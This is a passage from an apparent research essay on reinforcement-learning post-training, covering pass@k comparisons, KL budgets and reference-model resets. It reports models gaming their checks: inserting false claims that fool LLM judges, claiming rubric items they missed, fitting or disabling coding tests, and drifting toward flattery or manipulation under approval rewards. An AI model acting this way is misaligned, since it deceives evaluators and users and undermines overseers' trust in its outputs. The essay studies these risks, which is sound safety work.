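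The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public test, it preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. This ranked the 8-billion-parameter policy above much stronger systems such as o4-mini.

This is the closest automated parallel to the oracle argument. The answers contained false statements that raised their scores, and training produced these statements without any examples of them. They probably wouldn't fool people, since someone who asks for a story will notice that they haven't received one, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

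It is less clear whether training selected a strategy the model already had or constructed a new one. Assistants often refuse requests, cite rules and comment on their own answers, so the starting model already had the parts. Training may have combined them gradually, rewarding each step, but the paper doesn't report how often the complete strategy appeared before training. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps without a KL penalty, because the researchers hadn't found that the penalty improved performance. The experiment therefore shows what long training can produce when nothing keeps the policy close to its reference model.

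Milder forms of self-assessment appear when judges score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a model trained this way increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the required explanation was missing. A keyword search flagged claims of meeting the rubric in 3,082 of 4,096 answers, though some of these claims may have been true.

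Training on a rubric can also reward answers for including more claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was for mentioning particular points, and the trained model had learned to write longer answers that mentioned more of them.

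### From code to persuasion

The models Khalifa and colleagues trained also exploited tests on other programming tasks. On a standard set of coding problems, exploits made up 3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions before this training and 38 percent afterwards. The model now wrote code to fit the visible tests instead of disabling them. Khalifa and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to reward models for ordinary language.

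In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that the habit carried over less to other kinds of writing. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, in programming environments that it could exploit. Its exploitation rate on one coding test rose from 3 to 38 percent. The rate rose only slightly on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored on its number of grateful phrases, though the model had often exploited these tasks before this training.

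Exploits in code are also unusually dependable. Disabling a test earns full marks every time, while flattery pleases some people and annoys others. Manipulative answers would therefore usually have a lower value of what Lyu and colleagues call the acceptance rate. But their starting rate can be far higher. If a model flatters users in 10 percent of its answers and a third of those earn a high score, a batch of 256 contains eight or nine rewarded examples. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploits spread with as few as two rewarded examples per step.

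That comparison applies only where honest answers usually score badly, as they did on the hard mathematics problems. If people approve of candid and flattering answers equally, flattery gains no advantage from being common. The coding results are therefore most relevant when the model can't answer a question correctly, as in the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, or when people don't want to hear the correct answer, as in the therapy conversations simulated by Williams and colleagues.

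## Whether training stays within the starting model's reach

Researchers can test the selection view on problems whose answers a program can check. If training only makes existing answers more likely, the starting model should at least occasionally solve every problem the trained model solves. A problem the starting model fails thousands of times but the trained model solves reliably would count against the view. Several studies of ordinary training have found few such problems, but studies of longer or more carefully staged training have found some.

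### Solving a problem at least once

These comparisons use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a starting model solves problem A in 10 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Training raises the rate for A to 90 percent and lowers the rate for B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6 to 45 percent. But in 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

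When a starting model catches up with the trained model at large k, it could already produce the correct answers in a practical number of samples, and training mainly made them more frequent. Making an answer certain when it appears about once in k samples takes a KL distance of about ln k nats, which is 4.2 nats for k = 64 and 9.0 nats for k = 8,192.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than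 its trained version did. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it had solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

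Yue and colleagues trained their own policies without a KL penalty, and the range of problems those policies could solve still narrowed. The policies therefore stayed within the starting model's reach without an explicit KL limit. A likely reason is that this kind of training can reward only answers the policy has sampled. When the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, so the penalty didn't preserve the starting model's range either.

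Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, can by contrast extend the model's reach before reinforcement learning begins. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The distilled version solved more problems than the base model across the whole range of k.

### Which problems a model gains and loses

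A model's average score can stay the same while it starts solving some problems and stops solving others. In a revised version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models by giving both the same questions and the same number of attempts, usually between 1,024 and 16,384, and recording which questions each solved at least once.

Two of the trained models came from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), had presented it as evidence that longer training can expand what a model is able to solve. The table gives the number of questions in each group.

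| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, and newly solved questions made up at most 2 percent of any model's successes. Some of these changes are due to chance. If two identical models each had a one in 2,048 chance of solving a question per attempt, and each made 2,048 attempts, only one would solve it about 46 percent of the time. But chance alone should produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it can't easily explain why ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175.

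Training can make a large practical difference while staying within the starting model's reach. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model succeeded on 12 percent of first attempts and the ProRL model on 96 percent. Given 2,048 attempts at each puzzle, both models solved them all. If the starting model's success rate had been 12 percent on every puzzle, the improvement would have required a KL divergence of only about 1.9 nats.

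Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics dataset. Training it to imitate written solutions maintained or increased the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in a single attempt (40.8 percent against 36.0) but fewer within 256 attempts (55.2 percent against 66.9).

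A starting model's reach depends on its earlier training. The ProRL models started from a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so these comparisons don't show whether ProRL stayed within the reach of the original pretrained model. Wu and colleagues also note that the checks may accept a correct final answer with bad reasoning. Even rare mistakes like this can matter when a model gets thousands of attempts.

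Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside the network for the source of the improvement from training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, short training on mathematics mostly strengthened features related to layout, such as step breaks and the marks around a final answer. Artificially strengthening those features in the untrained model raised its score from 5 to 19.2 percent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5 percent. This score counted only correct answers in a particular format. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so much of the apparent improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

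They also examined 29 problems that a related model got right after training but had got wrong before it, when always choosing its most likely next token. When they sampled the starting model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate per attempt was 23.5 percent, so these problems were never far out of reach. This is good evidence about short training on fairly easy questions but little evidence about harder ones.

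Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy, counted regardless of answer format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which Du and colleagues describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The 64-sample test used the other model, so it doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already produce these additional solutions before training.

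### Training that went further

Wu and colleagues found some tasks on which the ProRL model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts they allowed. One involved spotting the rule in a row of coloured cells, and another was a larger version of the graph puzzle. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues cite a possible explanation from other researchers: starting models have already learned mathematics well, so reinforcement learning has more to add elsewhere.

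*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia report on the same line of models, describes an average improvement of 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of this came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, even on simple problems. A large gain in first-attempt accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in its training text. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept every robot whose tape contained a given sequence of colours.

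Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress. The researchers then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded programs for the share of tests passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still far below 1 percent of answers.
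2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1 percent. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

The number of samples helps explain the long wait. Each step used 768 answers, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 rewarded answers in 450 steps. The first stage only had to make complete solutions common enough for the second stage to find and reward. It didn't have to teach the model to solve the puzzles.

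The starting model may also have had a small chance of success that the test missed. It made 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, and having no successes means its average success rate was probably below one in 4,300. The result therefore doesn't contradict the mathematics of exact support, but it does show that training can make a model reliably produce an answer that didn't appear in 12,800 samples from the starting model.

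This approach didn't always work. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on easier puzzles first. Practice at recognizing colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but equally difficult practice at treating the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, rewarding partial success helped a little at first, but the model never produced a complete solution.

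Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prepared models differently. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each training problem. They then gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, 10 that it rarely solved and 10 that it had failed 256 times. After that, they used reinforcement learning on problems suited to the model's current ability.

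Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts (counting a problem once for each model that failed it). After training, they could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before. The gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because imitating a teacher can also add new solutions.

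Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for this kind of reasoning, solved only 15.2 percent of a standard set of math problems on the first attempt. If the test cut off its answers or parsed them incorrectly, part of the improvement may have come from fixing those problems.

### How small steps add up

Preparation matters because GRPO, the training algorithm that Sun's and Cai's teams both used, depends on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt fails, that prompt contributes nothing to the update. Partial credit gives failed answers different rewards, and easier problems or worked solutions make it more likely that at least one answer succeeds.

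Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive how fast an uncommon choice can grow. For answers of a single token and training without a KL penalty, the expected change in the score that the network gives token v is

η · π(v) · [ (1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u) ],

where the sum covers all other tokens u, η is the learning rate, and A is a token's advantage, the amount by which its reward beats the average. The factor π(v) means that a token with a probability of one in a million moves only about a thousandth as fast as an equally good token with a probability of one in 1,000.

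Training therefore begins by strengthening good answers that are already common, which can push rarer ones out of reach. Once a common answer dominates, its advantage shrinks towards zero. A rarer answer that scores better can then become more common, provided training still samples it occasionally. This may be why a model's reach shrinks in some studies and expands in others. It also fits the runs in which Lyu and colleagues saw one exploit give way to another that the judge accepted more often.

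Suppose a complicated answer requires five refinements, and each appears in one of every 100 answers that already contain the previous ones. The starting model gives the complete answer with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so two million samples would almost certainly not contain it. But if each refinement earns a little more reward, training can make the first one common. The second then appears in about one answer in 100, so training can make it common too, and so on for the rest.

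Each update in this chain selects among the current policy's answers. Yet the final policy usually gives an answer that the starting model would almost never have given. The selection view is right about each step, but that doesn't limit where a long series of steps can lead.

Making the complete answer certain requires a KL divergence of at least 23 nats from the original model, whether training gets there gradually or all at once. With a budget of 10 nats, always measured from the original model, the policy could give the complete answer at most about 46 percent of the time. If the developer instead replaces the reference model after each refinement, no stage needs more than 4.6 nats, so the budget never restricts training.

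### Whether current training is limited by KL at all

Much published training on checkable problems uses no KL penalty. Yue and colleagues left it out, following two earlier recipes, to avoid constraining what the model could learn. *Scaling Up RL* cites four works that argue for removing it because models naturally move away from their starting point when they learn to reason at length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes methods that rely on other techniques for stability instead of explicit regularization.

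Other recipes keep a very small penalty, such as *Scaling Up RL*, which used a β of 0.0001. Taken literally, that means one point of reward would offset a KL divergence of 10,000 nats, although the actual trade-off may be quite different, as with other published coefficients. The Nvidia researchers kept the penalty because it helped stabilize training and keep the policy's answers varied.

Even this small penalty could eventually slow learning, so the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy several times over eight successive training runs, usually when progress stopped or test scores fell. The survey describes the same technique in ProRL, where the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference would otherwise stall training after a few hundred steps.

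Developers can also reset the reference in training on human feedback. As in Song and Zhu's repeated rounds, resetting at the same β leads to the same optimal policy as keeping the original reference with a smaller β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting worked better in practice. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the policy near answers for which the reward model was reliable in the previous round. A moving reference may therefore reduce exploitation of the reward model while allowing the policy to drift far from the starting model.

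Lambert reports that a KL penalty remains more common when developers train on human preferences. However, they usually measure it from an instruction-tuned model rather than the pretrained one. An assistant may also go through both kinds of training, as OLMo 3 did, and a strict KL limit in one stage doesn't limit the changes made in another.

These recipes come from researchers who publish their settings, mostly for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Comparable details are hard to find for the leading commercial models of 2026. To judge how close such a model is to its pretrained version, outsiders would need to know the weight of any penalty, the reference model for each stage, how often developers reset that reference, and the total divergence at the end.

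The third view, that current training moves models too far for closeness to protect anyone, is therefore correct about many published recipes for reasoning, none of which keeps the final policy within a fixed KL distance of the pretrained model. But Yue and colleagues' results show that removing the limit doesn't necessarily take a model beyond the starting model's reach. Ordinary training without a penalty can stay within that reach because it finds nothing else to reward. This is a much weaker safeguard than a KL limit, since better exploration or a more informative reward could remove it without any change to the penalty.

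### From solving problems to influencing people

All of these studies measured problem-solving, and none tested whether training made a model more deceptive or manipulative. Their results about which answers training can find may still apply to manipulation, because the algorithm uses only the reward an answer receives, whether a grader gave it for a correct solution or because the wording was charming.

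Approval ratings may be especially good at leading a model step by step. Sun and colleagues had to add partial credit because their original reward gave nothing for a near miss. Ratings from 1 to 10 give partial credit automatically, whether they come from a person or a reward model. If slightly more flattering answers score slightly higher, training can gradually lead to much more flattering ones. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, harmful replies became more extreme in this way over successive rounds.

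However, training can follow such a path only if it exists and each step is rewarded more than the last. Sun and colleagues' failed attempts show that partial rewards and easier tasks don't always lead to the final goal. A half-developed attempt at an unfamiliar kind of manipulation might confuse or annoy the evaluator, and training would then discourage it. Nobody has shown whether approval can lead a language model step by step to a kind of manipulation that has no human precedent.

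Evidence that training stays within the starting model's reach isn't reassuring about familiar kinds of manipulation. A tester could easily miss a behaviour that the starting model shows once in 2,048 answers, and training can turn an occasional success into a reliable one, as it did in the graph puzzles. The narrowing that Wu and colleagues found could remove rare manipulative answers, but only if evaluators prefer other answers. If they prefer the manipulative ones, training could instead remove rare honest answers.

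Pass@k would also be harder to measure for manipulation than for factory puzzles, because a person or language model judging the answers might miss the most successful manipulation. A starting model could then appear never to manipulate anyone.
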